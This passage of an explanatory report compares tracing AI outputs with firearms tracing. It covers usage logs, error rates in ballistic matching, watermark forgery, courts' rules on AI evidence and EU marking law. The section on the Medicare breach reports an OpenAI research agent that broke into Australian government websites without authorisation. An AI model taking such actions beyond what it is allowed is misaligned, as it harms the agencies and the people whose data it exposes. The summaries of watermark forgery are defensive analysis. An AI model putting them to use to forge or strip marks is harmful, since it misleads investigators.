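An account is also easy to replace. According to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI banned an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar for violent content in June 2025, but a second account stayed active. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A provider may have all the relevant log entries and still not realise that two accounts belong to the same person.

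### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed the break-in from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

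| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
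| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

This was a best case for attribution because the agent, the model and the records all belonged to OpenAI, and nobody was trying to hide. Yet nobody at OpenAI looked at the relevant entries for up to 54 days. The company found them only because the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to review billions of past training and evaluation runs.

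OpenAI then waited about four more weeks because it wanted to give the government a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and its handling of them. It says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and triggered an urgent review by staff.

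Faster monitoring would fix only part of this, because the company that owns the log decides which victims hear about it. OpenAI's agents also reached sites belonging to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, and OpenAI judged that a fourth incident was not serious enough to meet its own test for disclosure. Anthropic announced in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but as of late September it had not publicly named them.

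A gun trace depends less on goodwill, because police already have the gun and each business that handled it must reply within 24 hours. The Australian agency, by contrast, did not know it had anything to ask about.

### Who else might have a record?

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer receives no requests to log. Casper and colleagues contrast this with hosted models, whose providers can check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Other companies may still have dealt with the user, so investigators could look for those companies' records instead.

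**Download records.** A site such as Hugging Face can log the network address that fetched a model and, if the user had signed in, the account. For a popular model, the log lists millions of downloads and doesn't show what anyone did with the file. It is far more useful for an obscure model. If investigators could show that a fraud operation used a variant with only 40 downloads, they could reasonably check all 40. But people can avoid being logged by getting the file from a friend or another website, and once they have it they can run the model offline.

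**Identity checks.** Some developers require people to sign in, accept a licence and give contact details before downloading a model, but usually nobody verifies those details. A hosting site could ask for identity documents, but anyone who passed the check could then share the file with people who hadn't, as happened when Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Checking the people who upload models looks more promising, because there are far fewer of them and the site could tell police who had published a model built for abuse. However, the publisher could move to a site with weaker checks, and would often not be the person who misused the model.

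Inference hosts, the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, can keep the same logs as OpenAI or Anthropic. An investigator tracing a message from Claude can start with Anthropic, but may not know which host to ask about an open-weight model because dozens may offer it. Some hosts promise not to store prompts. Others receive requests through an intermediary, so they see the intermediary's account and not the customer's. An offender can also look for a host that keeps few records or operates in a country that gives foreign police little help.

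**Rented computing.** People can also rent a powerful machine by the hour and install a model on it themselves. The computing provider knows who paid, when the machine ran and how much data went in and out. It normally doesn't see the prompts, and customers would object if it looked. The running times could still support other evidence, for example if a machine ran only while a wave of fraudulent messages was going out. With a warrant, police might recover the disk if the customer hadn't deleted it.

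An offender can avoid all rental records by owning the hardware. A laptop can run a small language model that writes convincing messages, and a home computer with a good graphics card can generate images. The largest open-weight models need several expensive processors, so most people who want them have to use a hosting service or rent hardware. Rental records are therefore more likely to exist for harms that need a very capable model, such as attacks on well-defended networks, than for fraud or abusive images.

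### Following the delivery instead

Investigators can also trace how the output reached its victims, without examining the model. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had not made the calls.

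The calls could be traced despite the false number because each phone company that carries a call knows which company handed it over. An industry group that traces illegal calls could therefore start with the voters' phone companies and work back one step at a time. This led to Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network, and then to its customer, a Texas business called Life Corporation. New Hampshire's attorney general named Life Corporation on 6 February, 16 days after the calls.

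Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording for $150, and produced text messages and payment records. His client was Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who then admitted arranging the calls. The voice had come from ElevenLabs, a hosted service that reportedly suspended the account responsible within days. But that account could lead only to whoever had made the recording. The phone records, the payment and Carpenter's statements revealed Kramer's role.

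The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. Lingo, which had vouched for the number without proper checks, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He did not dispute at trial that he was behind the calls. He said he meant them as a warning about AI, and his lawyer argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it.

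The phone trace did not depend on where the voice was generated. If Carpenter had used an open-weight model on a home computer, investigators would have had no ElevenLabs account to examine, but they would still have had the call records, the payment and the messages. Tracing how the output was delivered is therefore the most promising way to investigate many harms done with local models.

Tracing works less well when the delivery leaves few records. A call that enters the country through a foreign carrier may be traceable only as far as the border. Fraudsters can send messages from stolen accounts and take payment through intermediaries, who may know nothing about the people they work for. Offenders who swap abusive images on the dark web may not pay each other, and the sites are designed to hide visitors' IP addresses. In the Maine case, investigators needed an undercover agent to get the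 first useful clue.

### How much should a service keep?

Keeping logs longer makes a trace more likely to succeed. Many services delete some or all of their records after about 30 days unless they have to keep them for a legal dispute or a safety concern. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to find the intrusion, and a strict 30-day rule could have erased the entries first. Fraud victims can also take months to realise what has happened.

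But a large store of private conversations is itself dangerous. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories. A thief would learn much more about people from a chatbot's logs than from a shop's sales records, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems.

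Logging may also deter people from asking chatbots about sensitive subjects. Penney found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. Reading about terrorism is legal, so at least some of the lost visits were probably from people who meant no harm. Chatbot users might react differently, but their prompts usually reveal more about them than an article's title does. Heavy logging could also push some users, including the people investigators most want to find, towards local models.

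A service could reduce these risks by storing only a hash of each reply, with the account and the time. Anyone who had the exact reply could ask which account had received it, but neither the company nor a thief could read the conversations. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 10 billion replies would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Short replies would need extra protection, because a thief could hash likely sentences and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into each hash would prevent this if the key was stored separately.

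However, a hash matches only an exact copy of the text. In the Maine case, the administrator passed on both full and partial replies, and only the full ones, if copied exactly, would have matched. Hashing five-word sequences separately would handle partial copies, but it would reveal more to anyone who had the key and wanted to test guesses. A company with only hashes could not have discovered the Medicare breach, because its staff had to read what the agent had done.

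### The fight over gun records

Americans have argued about a similar choice for decades. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 forbids ATF to issue regulations that create a federal register of guns, gun owners or sales. Dealers keep their own sales records and send them to ATF when they go out of business.

Critics say that ATF's collection of records from closed dealers has become the register that Congress prohibited. In *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun Database*, an October 2026 article on the conservative website Townhall, Vespa (2026) put the collection at 1.4 billion records and called it illegal. The article covers questions from the Republican congressman Michael Cloud. The figure can't be a count of gun owners, since it comes to about four records per person in the country. On 18 November, a House subcommittee questioned ATF's record-keeping.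 Targeted News Service carries a statement from the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, headlined with a demand that ATF's retention policies respect the Second Amendment.

ATF's main defence is that it stores the records as images that staff can't search by a buyer's name, so they can trace a gun to its buyer but can't look up all the guns a person has bought. Critics reply that a later government could make the images searchable, and software that reads scanned forms makes this cheaper every year. The restriction therefore depends on the current rules and budget limits staying in place.

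Most AI logs have no such restriction. Providers normally file conversations by account, so once police have a name and a warrant, the company can hand over everything that person asked. Storing only hashes would come closer to the gun system, since police would need the output before they could find the account. Congress could also leave prompt records with the companies and forbid the government to collect them in one place, as it did with gun sale records. That would limit government surveillance, but the companies would still have the conversations.

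## What does a match prove?

A match can be good enough for a lead but far too weak for a conviction. If a search of ballistic images returns ten possible guns, detectives can look into all ten, and the wrong ones mostly waste their time. A jury needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison.

Statisticians measure the strength of a match with the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the result is if the suspected source is the right one with how probable it is if the source is something else:

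LR = P(result, if same source) / P(result, if different source)

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 100 means the result is 100 times as probable if the suspected gun fired the cartridge case. It does not mean that the odds are 100 to 1 that the gun fired it, because those odds also depend on the other evidence:

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, 2024) gives the example of a match that multiplies the odds that a gun is the right one by 10,000. If the gun is on a list of 100,000 equally likely guns, its odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to only 1 to 10, so it is still probably the wrong gun. If other evidence had already cut the list to four guns, the same match would raise the odds to thousands to one.

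### How often are firearms examiners wrong?

Examiners testified for decades before anyone had good measurements of their error rates. In 2009 a National Academies committee recommended studies to measure those rates. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) specifically asked for "black box" studies, according to *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019). In these studies, researchers give examiners items whose source only the researchers know, and record the answers without asking how the examiners reached them. PCAST found only one properly designed study of firearms examiners, with 218 participants, and concluded that the field had not yet established its validity.

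The FBI and Ames Laboratory, a government research centre, then ran a larger study. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports the results for 173 examiners who made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. In each comparison, the examiner compared one questioned item with two from a known gun of the same model. The researchers made the task hard by using steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and many guns made one after another in a factory.

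Examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.93% of cartridge cases and 0.66% of bullets when the items compared came from different guns. When the items came from the same gun, they wrongly ruled out a match for 1.87% of cartridge cases and 2.87% of bullets.

Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from two pistol models, using guns that had been in circulation. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 5 of 900 comparisons between different guns (0.6%) and wrongly ruled out a match in 1 of 911 comparisons involving the same gun.

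These averages combine examiners with very different error rates. In the FBI study, about four in five made no errors on bullets, and a similar share made none on cartridge cases. But one examiner declared a match for 4 of 18 sets of bullets from different guns. A jury needs to know how reliable the testifying examiner is, and that examiner may be much better or worse than average.

NIST and Noblis, a research company, published a study in 2024 that included damaged bullets like those police find at crime scenes. Two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false identifications. The Bullet Black Box Working Group, a group of firearms experts, considered what the results meant for casework in *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025). They warned against quoting one overall error rate, because the results varied with the gun, the ammunition and the damage to the bullet.

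The working group also found that a second examiner given a comparison that had produced a false identification never repeated the error. Laboratories could therefore catch many false matches by having a second examiner repeat the comparison without knowing the first answer. Only 12% of the participants worked for agencies that always required this.

Examiners also do not always give the same answer when they see the same items again. The FBI study set aside 5,700 comparisons to test this (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*). On average, examiners repeated their earlier answer 78% of the time for items from the same gun and 65% of the time for items from different guns (Monson and colleagues, 2023). Many of the changes were to or from "inconclusive".

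The true error rate in casework could be higher or lower than these studies suggest. The FBI chose unusually hard comparisons, which would raise the measured rate. The studies also left out checks that laboratories have. But the participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and 173 of the 256 people who expressed interest took part, so the least confident may have dropped out.

NIST has been preparing its own review of the field's scientific foundations and presented early work on it in 2022. In late November 2026, NIST's *Firearm Examination* web page still listed the draft as unreleased.

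### Is "inconclusive" a wrong answer?

Examiners can also call the marks inconclusive. In the FBI study, they did so for about half of the cartridge cases and two-thirds of the bullets from different guns. The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers count these answers. The table shows the rate calculated in three ways from the study's published counts.

| How "inconclusive" counts | False positive rate, bullets | False positive rate, cartridge cases |
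|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as an error | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Not at all | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| As an error | 66% | 51% |

PCAST excluded inconclusive answers when it calculated the earlier study's false positive rate as 1 in 66. Including them in the total gives a rate of about 1 in 100.

Many examiners regard "inconclusive" as the honest answer when the marks are poor. Critics reply that it lets examiners avoid mistakes in a test. Examiners might give definite answers more often in casework, where detectives want them and nobody knows the right answer. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) objects that researchers almost always count "inconclusive" as correct. But counting every such answer as an error is no better, since it treats an examiner who admits uncertainty like one who names the wrong gun.

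Guyll's team avoid the problem by measuring how often examiners give each answer when the same gun fired both items and when different guns did. Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 6.5% of same-gun pairs and 36% of different-gun pairs, so the answer is about 5.5 times as likely if the suspect's gun is the wrong one. For one of the two pistols, the Hi-Point C9, it is nearly 50 times as likely. A juror who treats "inconclusive" as no information misses evidence that favours the defendant. Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence.

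The same calculation shows how strong an identification is as evidence. Aggadi's team put the likelihood ratio in the FBI study at about 97 for bullets and 92 for cartridge cases. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than people assume. The team cite research in which both examiners and members of the public took "identification" as a stronger claim than even a ratio of 100,000 would justify.

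A ratio near 100 is especially weak evidence after a database search. If the right gun could be any of 100,000, an identification raises the odds for one of them to only about 1 in 1,000. The search also picks out the wrong guns whose marks look most like the right one's, so examiners probably make more false identifications among its candidates than they did in these studies.

### What courts let examiners tell a jury

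American courts have more often limited what firearms examiners can claim than barred their testimony. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled 4–3, in *Abruquah v. State*, that an examiner should not have told jurors without qualification that bullets from a murder scene came from the defendant's revolver. The examiner should have been allowed to tell them only whether the marks were consistent with that gun. The US Department of Justice also forbids its examiners to claim that they have excluded every other gun in the world.

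These limits remove the worst overstatements, but jurors can't tell from "consistent with" how strong the evidence is. A likelihood ratio would express that strength, although Aggadi and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know whether jurors can use one properly.

Canadian courts have been slower to set limits. Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, argues that the courts have admitted forensic firearms evidence for nearly a century largely on examiners' word. She wants judges to restrict examiners to conclusions the research supports, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026).

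Judges can also err by refusing to consider a challenge to forensic evidence. Law360's *Conn. Justices Order New Trial Over Gun Residue Science* reports that in 2026 the Connecticut Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the trial court had refused to hear a challenge to gunshot residue evidence. The case did not concern the marks on ammunition.

### Screening a million texts or testing one

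The same arithmetic applies to a watermark detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the texts from one model and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of all others. A platform uses it to screen a million texts, of which 100 come from the model. The detector flags 90 of those 100. It also flags about 100 of the other 999,900, so more than half of the flagged texts did not come from the model.

Now suppose a fraud investigator has a single message. A payment record and some seized notes suggest that the suspect used this model, and the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model wrote the message. The detector's likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000, so a match raises the odds from even to 9,000 to 1. If the investigator had started at 1%, a match would still raise the odds to about 91 to 1.

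The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but the match means more in the second because the investigator had other evidence before running the test. If the platform had found the suspect by screening a million texts, the investigator could not rerun the detector on the same text and count the result as new evidence.

A negative result would be weaker evidence. It would lower even odds to about 1 to 10, because the detector misses a tenth of the model's texts. Editing the text would make a miss more likely and so weaken the evidence further.

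Real detectors perform worse than this one. OpenAI's figures for 200-token psychology passages show 80% detection at a 1% false positive rate. That gives a likelihood ratio of 80, slightly lower than that of a firearms examiner's identification. Mistral's figures give about 900. A match at either ratio is useful for choosing which leads to follow, but could not support a conviction without other evidence.

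The false positive rate must also hold for the kind of text in dispute. A developer who measured it on news articles can't assume it applies to form letters, which repeat stock phrases. If the true rate for form letters were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the ratio in the example would fall from 9,000 to 900.

### Planted cartridge cases

Even a correct match can point to an innocent person if somebody planted the evidence. In June 1970 someone shot Harvey and Jeannette Crewe at their farm in New Zealand. Police later produced a cartridge case from the couple's garden, and examiners matched it to a rifle belonging to a farmer, Arthur Allan Thomas. Two juries convicted Thomas of the murders. In 1980 a Royal Commission concluded that Thomas's rifle had fired the cartridge, but that detectives had planted the case in the garden. Thomas had by then been pardoned, after nine years in custody.

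Criminals could also plant cases, for example by collecting some at a shooting range and dropping them at a crime scene. Microstamping would make this more tempting, since each case could lead police to the name of a gun's buyer. Police can check whether the cases fit the bullets, the number of shots and the place where the shooter stood. In the Crewe case, part of the evidence of planting was that the manufacturer had not loaded that type of cartridge case with the kind of bullet that killed the couple. Nobody can say how common planting is, because a successful plant looks like an ordinary match.

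### Forged watermarks

Spoofing means forging a mark so that an output appears to come from a source that did not make it. Someone might do this to send investigators to the wrong company, to damage that company's reputation, or to make a human statement look machine-made.

Forging a watermark can be cheap. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev forged several leading text watermarks without the secret keys, spending less than $50 per watermark and succeeding more than 80% of the time on average. In 2025, Müller and colleagues forged some image watermarks after seeing only one marked picture. Both teams attacked watermarks from published research, so their success rates may not apply to the systems companies use in 2026.

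A detector's false positive rate counts only accidental matches, not forgeries. Suppose 1 in 100 of the suspicious texts that did not come from a model carries a forged copy of its watermark. The likelihood ratio in the earlier example would then fall from 9,000 to about 89. Making the detector more accurate would barely help, because nearly all the false matches would be forgeries.

A hosted model's best defence against forgery is its usage log. If the provider finds the watermark but has no record of a similar reply, investigators have good reason to suspect forgery. This works only if the provider kept the log for long enough. A genuine reply that an offender edited would still match both the watermark and the log, even though the harmful words may be the offender's.

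Forged watermarks can also leave traces. In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues reported statistical differences between genuinely watermarked text and text from forgers who had learned to imitate the watermark. The tests need fairly long texts to work well, so they are less useful against short fraudulent messages.

Another approach, which Fairoze and colleagues proposed in 2023, embeds a digital signature in the text itself. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, which cannot be used to sign. But the signature needs a long text, and edits can easily break it, as Puccetti found with unforgeable watermarks in general.

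If all copies of an open-weight model share a watermark, nobody needs to forge it, because anyone can download the model and produce genuinely marked text. If the developer instead gave each downloader a copy with a unique mark, someone else who obtained that copy could use it to frame the original downloader. The developer would have no usage log with which to expose the deception.

### Can a defendant test a secret key?

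A defence lawyer who doubts a ballistic match can hire another examiner to put the same cartridge cases under a microscope. Checking a watermark is harder, because the same key usually both adds and detects it. A company that revealed the key would help people forge or remove the watermark. But if the company keeps the key secret, the defendant has to trust a test that only the company can run.

Disclosing the key could do even more damage to an open-weight model's watermark. Anyone who had GaussMark's key could subtract it from the weights and publish an unwatermarked copy of the model.

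To show with 95% confidence that the company's detector has a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000, an expert would have to test about 30,000 unmarked texts and get no false matches. Those texts would also need to resemble the disputed one. Allowing the defence to submit a few texts would therefore not solve the problem, and companies restrict bulk testing to protect their watermarks.

Courts have faced a similar conflict over software that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence's experts be given access to the source code of one such program, TrueAllele. TrueAllele's developer had argued that the code was a trade secret, so the experts would have to work under a protective order that restricted what they could share.

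A judge could handle a watermark key in the same way. The defence's expert could examine the key and run tests on the company's premises, or a neutral laboratory could test texts that the defence chose. The company could also publish a hash of the key before any case arose, so that the expert could later confirm that the company had not changed it. These arrangements would protect the key better than disclosing it in open court, but some defendants couldn't afford the experts. If the company refused to take part, the judge might have to exclude the match.

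Usage logs and signed metadata cause less trouble because a provider can produce one account's records without weakening its system, and anyone can check a digital signature without the private key.

### From the source to the offender

Even a match that survives all these challenges identifies only a gun, a model or an account. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports the results of a 2016 US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey that asked prisoners how they had obtained the guns they had with them during their crimes.

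| How prisoners obtained the gun | Share of prisoners who had a gun during the crime |
|---|---|
| On the street or from the underground market | 43% |
| From family or a friend, or as a gift | 25% |
| Found it at the scene of the crime | 7% |
| Stole it | 6% |
| Bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name | 7% |

If the prisoners' answers in this survey are typical, even a perfect trace to a gun's first buyer would directly name the offender in only about 1 case in 14. The survey relied on prisoners' own accounts, and offenders whom police never caught may get their guns differently. Theft probably also plays a larger part than the survey's 6% suggests, because someone else may have stolen a gun before selling it on the street.

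The first buyer can still be a useful witness. A buyer who gave the gun to a relative may be able to identify the offender at once, while one who reported it stolen in a burglary three years earlier may know nothing. Police would make a serious mistake if they treated either as a suspect because of the match alone.

An AI account can change hands even more easily than a gun, because several people can use it at once. A family may share one subscription, and a company's engineering team may send requests through the same access key. An investigator could learn from the log that the account produced a fraudulent message, but not which of 20 employees asked for it. Login times, network addresses and the employees' computers might narrow the list.

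Criminals also steal and resell access. In February 2025 Microsoft named four members of a group it calls Storm-2139, in countries including Iran and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials exposed online, used them to get into AI services, and sold that access with instructions for making harmful images. Some buyers made fake intimate pictures of celebrities. A log entry for one of those pictures would have led first to the customer whose credentials the group had taken, then perhaps to the group, and only then to the person who asked for the picture.

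The theft of an access key can be harder to notice than the theft of a gun, because the key still works for its owner, who may not learn of the theft until an unusual bill arrives. An honest customer may therefore have no earlier theft report to show the police, as a gun owner might. Providers can help by recording the network address and device behind each request, so that a customer can show that the suspicious requests came from somewhere else.

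### How courts treat AI evidence in 2026

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert witness to show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But the rule does not clearly cover someone who only presents a machine's output. A detective could upload a picture to Google's public watermark detector, print the result and give it to the court without knowing how the detector works.

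The judiciary's evidence committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the first version, which would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. During the public comment period, from August 2025 to February 2026, many people objected that the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad.

The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft rule that covers only artificial intelligence. It would require notice to the other side and, normally, an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional cases, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

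Anyone challenging a watermark match could cite the draft's explanatory note, under which judges should consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the other side has access to it. A company that refused all outside testing would find it harder to get its detector's results into court. Lawyers could still dispute whether the draft's definition of AI, which covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", includes a detector that only counts words and calculates a score.

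The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. The rule is at least three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

One reason for the delay is that judges have seen few of these problems. In a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, only 15 reported having dealt with deepfakes, or convincing AI fakes (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). A witness told the committee in January that a search had found no case in which anyone had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). But groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union argue that courts already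 see AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

For now, courts can use existing rules. A provider's employee can certify a usage log as an ordinary business record. A qualified person can certify that a program correctly checked a file's signature, although this would not show that the signed statement was true. A watermark score would normally need an expert, who would have to explain the error rate and how it was measured.

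The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), to keep in reserve. A party who claimed that a recording was an AI fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. A watermark match could well meet the first requirement, but a missing C2PA manifest should not, because almost all genuine pictures lack one.

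Canadian judges have reached a similar position without a new rule. The Canadian Judicial Council's October 2026 guidelines warn against accepting a claim that evidence is fake just because the technology to fake it exists. They cite *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). Ontario is also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence for its civil courts (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

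No published court decision appears to have depended on an AI watermark or a C2PA record. In one of the best-known deepfake cases, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit in September 2025 after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a fake video of a witness. The judge became suspicious because the witness spoke in a monotone and kept repeating the same expressions.

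## What do current laws require of open-weight models?

Courts may soon see more AI watermarks and signed files, because China, the European Union and California now require companies to mark AI outputs. China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025, and the other two on 2 August 2026. All three apply mainly to companies that run AI services. They require much less of developers who publish weights, and almost nothing of people who run those weights at home.

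### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires anyone who provides an AI system that generates audio, images, video or text to mark its outputs in a form that software can read and make them detectable as AI-made. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

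That qualifier appears only in the sentence about quality. A provider could therefore argue that no available watermark survives heavy paraphrasing, but would struggle to argue that it doesn't have to mark long texts at all.

The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

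The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the article. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they were to apply only after formal adoption in every official language, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission now describes them as adopted on its website and offers the translations there. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

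### How a duty to mark weights disappeared

The technical details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues. The final version came out in June 2026. The table lists the commitments for signatories in three versions.

| Measure | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
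| Marks in open weights | Required | No separate measure | No separate measure |
| Marking by developers of generative models in general | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Fingerprinting or logging of outputs | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional, and never enough alone |

The European Commission's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), told signatories who release open-weight models to use marks "encoded in the weights during model training". The stated purpose of this measure was to help other companies that build products on those weights comply. Read literally, it would have excluded GaussMark, which a developer adds after training.

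In *Is it all becoming clear?*, the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out a legal problem with the draft, which put duties on the developers of models while the Act puts them on the providers of systems. The drafters seem to have accepted this kind of objection. In their *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain that they made everything that went beyond the Act voluntary. That explanation is about the law's reach, so it is not evidence that they thought marks in weights would fail.

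In the Code, fingerprinting means storing a perceptual hash of each output, not recognising a model by its traits. The final text allows fingerprinting and logging as extras, but limits them in ways that make them poorly suited to tracing. Companies may record only outputs, must let users control what is kept and for how long, and make no general commitment to retain prompts. Such a log could confirm that a system wrote a message without showing which account requested it.

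The final text also relaxes two requirements for models that people run themselves. Companies must normally protect the private key that signs a file's metadata, except where the setting makes this impossible, "for example in a local deployment scenario". Anyone who extracted such a key could sign other files with it. Companies must also usually forbid customers to strip metadata, but those that release models under open-source licences need only tell users that leaving it in place is good practice.

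### What a signatory's mark contains

The Code requires both signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The Code acknowledges that a watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text.

The metadata only has to record whether AI generated or altered the content. The Code encourages companies to add their name, the system's name and the time, and lets them decide whether to include the model's version. A match will usually identify the company even if the metadata doesn't name it, because each company's detector looks for that company's mark.

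Detectors must be free to use, and police get unlimited access. Companies may withhold text detectors from the general public while error rates remain high, but must still give access to police, researchers and journalists. A user can ask for a signed copy of the result with a hash of the tested content and the time of the test, which could help if a lawyer later disputes what the user tested.

An investigator still has to know which company's detector to try. The second draft would have solved this with a publicly readable watermark in every image, video and recording that identified the right detector. In the final text, this watermark is one of several ways to meet the February 2027 deadline. Companies can instead build a joint detector or adopt a standard way of passing queries between detectors. The watermark's advantage is that nobody has to run every detector.

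By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators. The list does not include Amazon, Apple, Stability AI, Hugging Face or xAI, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. Signing is voluntary, so these companies may still comply with Article 50. But the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that a company that has not signed must prove its compliance another way, and may have to compare its methods with the Code's.

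Meta had refused to sign the EU's separate 2025 code for general-purpose models, and xAI signed only its safety chapter (Euronews, 2025). By the time Meta signed the marking code, the duty to mark open weights had been dropped. That probably made signing easier for Meta, which has published many open-weight models, though it may have had other reasons.

### Why the EU covers systems but not models

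The AI Act exempts most open-source AI systems, but not those that fall under Article 50. The provider of a free image-making app therefore has the same duty to mark its outputs as the provider of a paid one.

Under the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 does not cover open-source components, including models, tools and software, because the article names only systems. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot, and a model is one component of it. Developers who publish a model are "encouraged" to mark its outputs, which would help the companies that build on it.

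A company that turns those weights into a chatbot under its own name becomes the provider and must mark the chatbot's output. It may rely on a mark that the developer built in, but it remains responsible if that mark doesn't work.

The boundary can be hard to draw, because a lawyer could call Stable Diffusion's original package of weights and marking script either a system or a set of components.

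Developers of the most capable general-purpose models may also face a marking requirement under Article 55 of the Act, which obliges them to reduce "systemic risks". The guidelines suggest that marking could be part of this where appropriate. This is much narrower than a general duty to mark, and most of the models that fraudsters can run on a laptop would be too small for Article 55 to cover.

### What the EU rules leave unmarked

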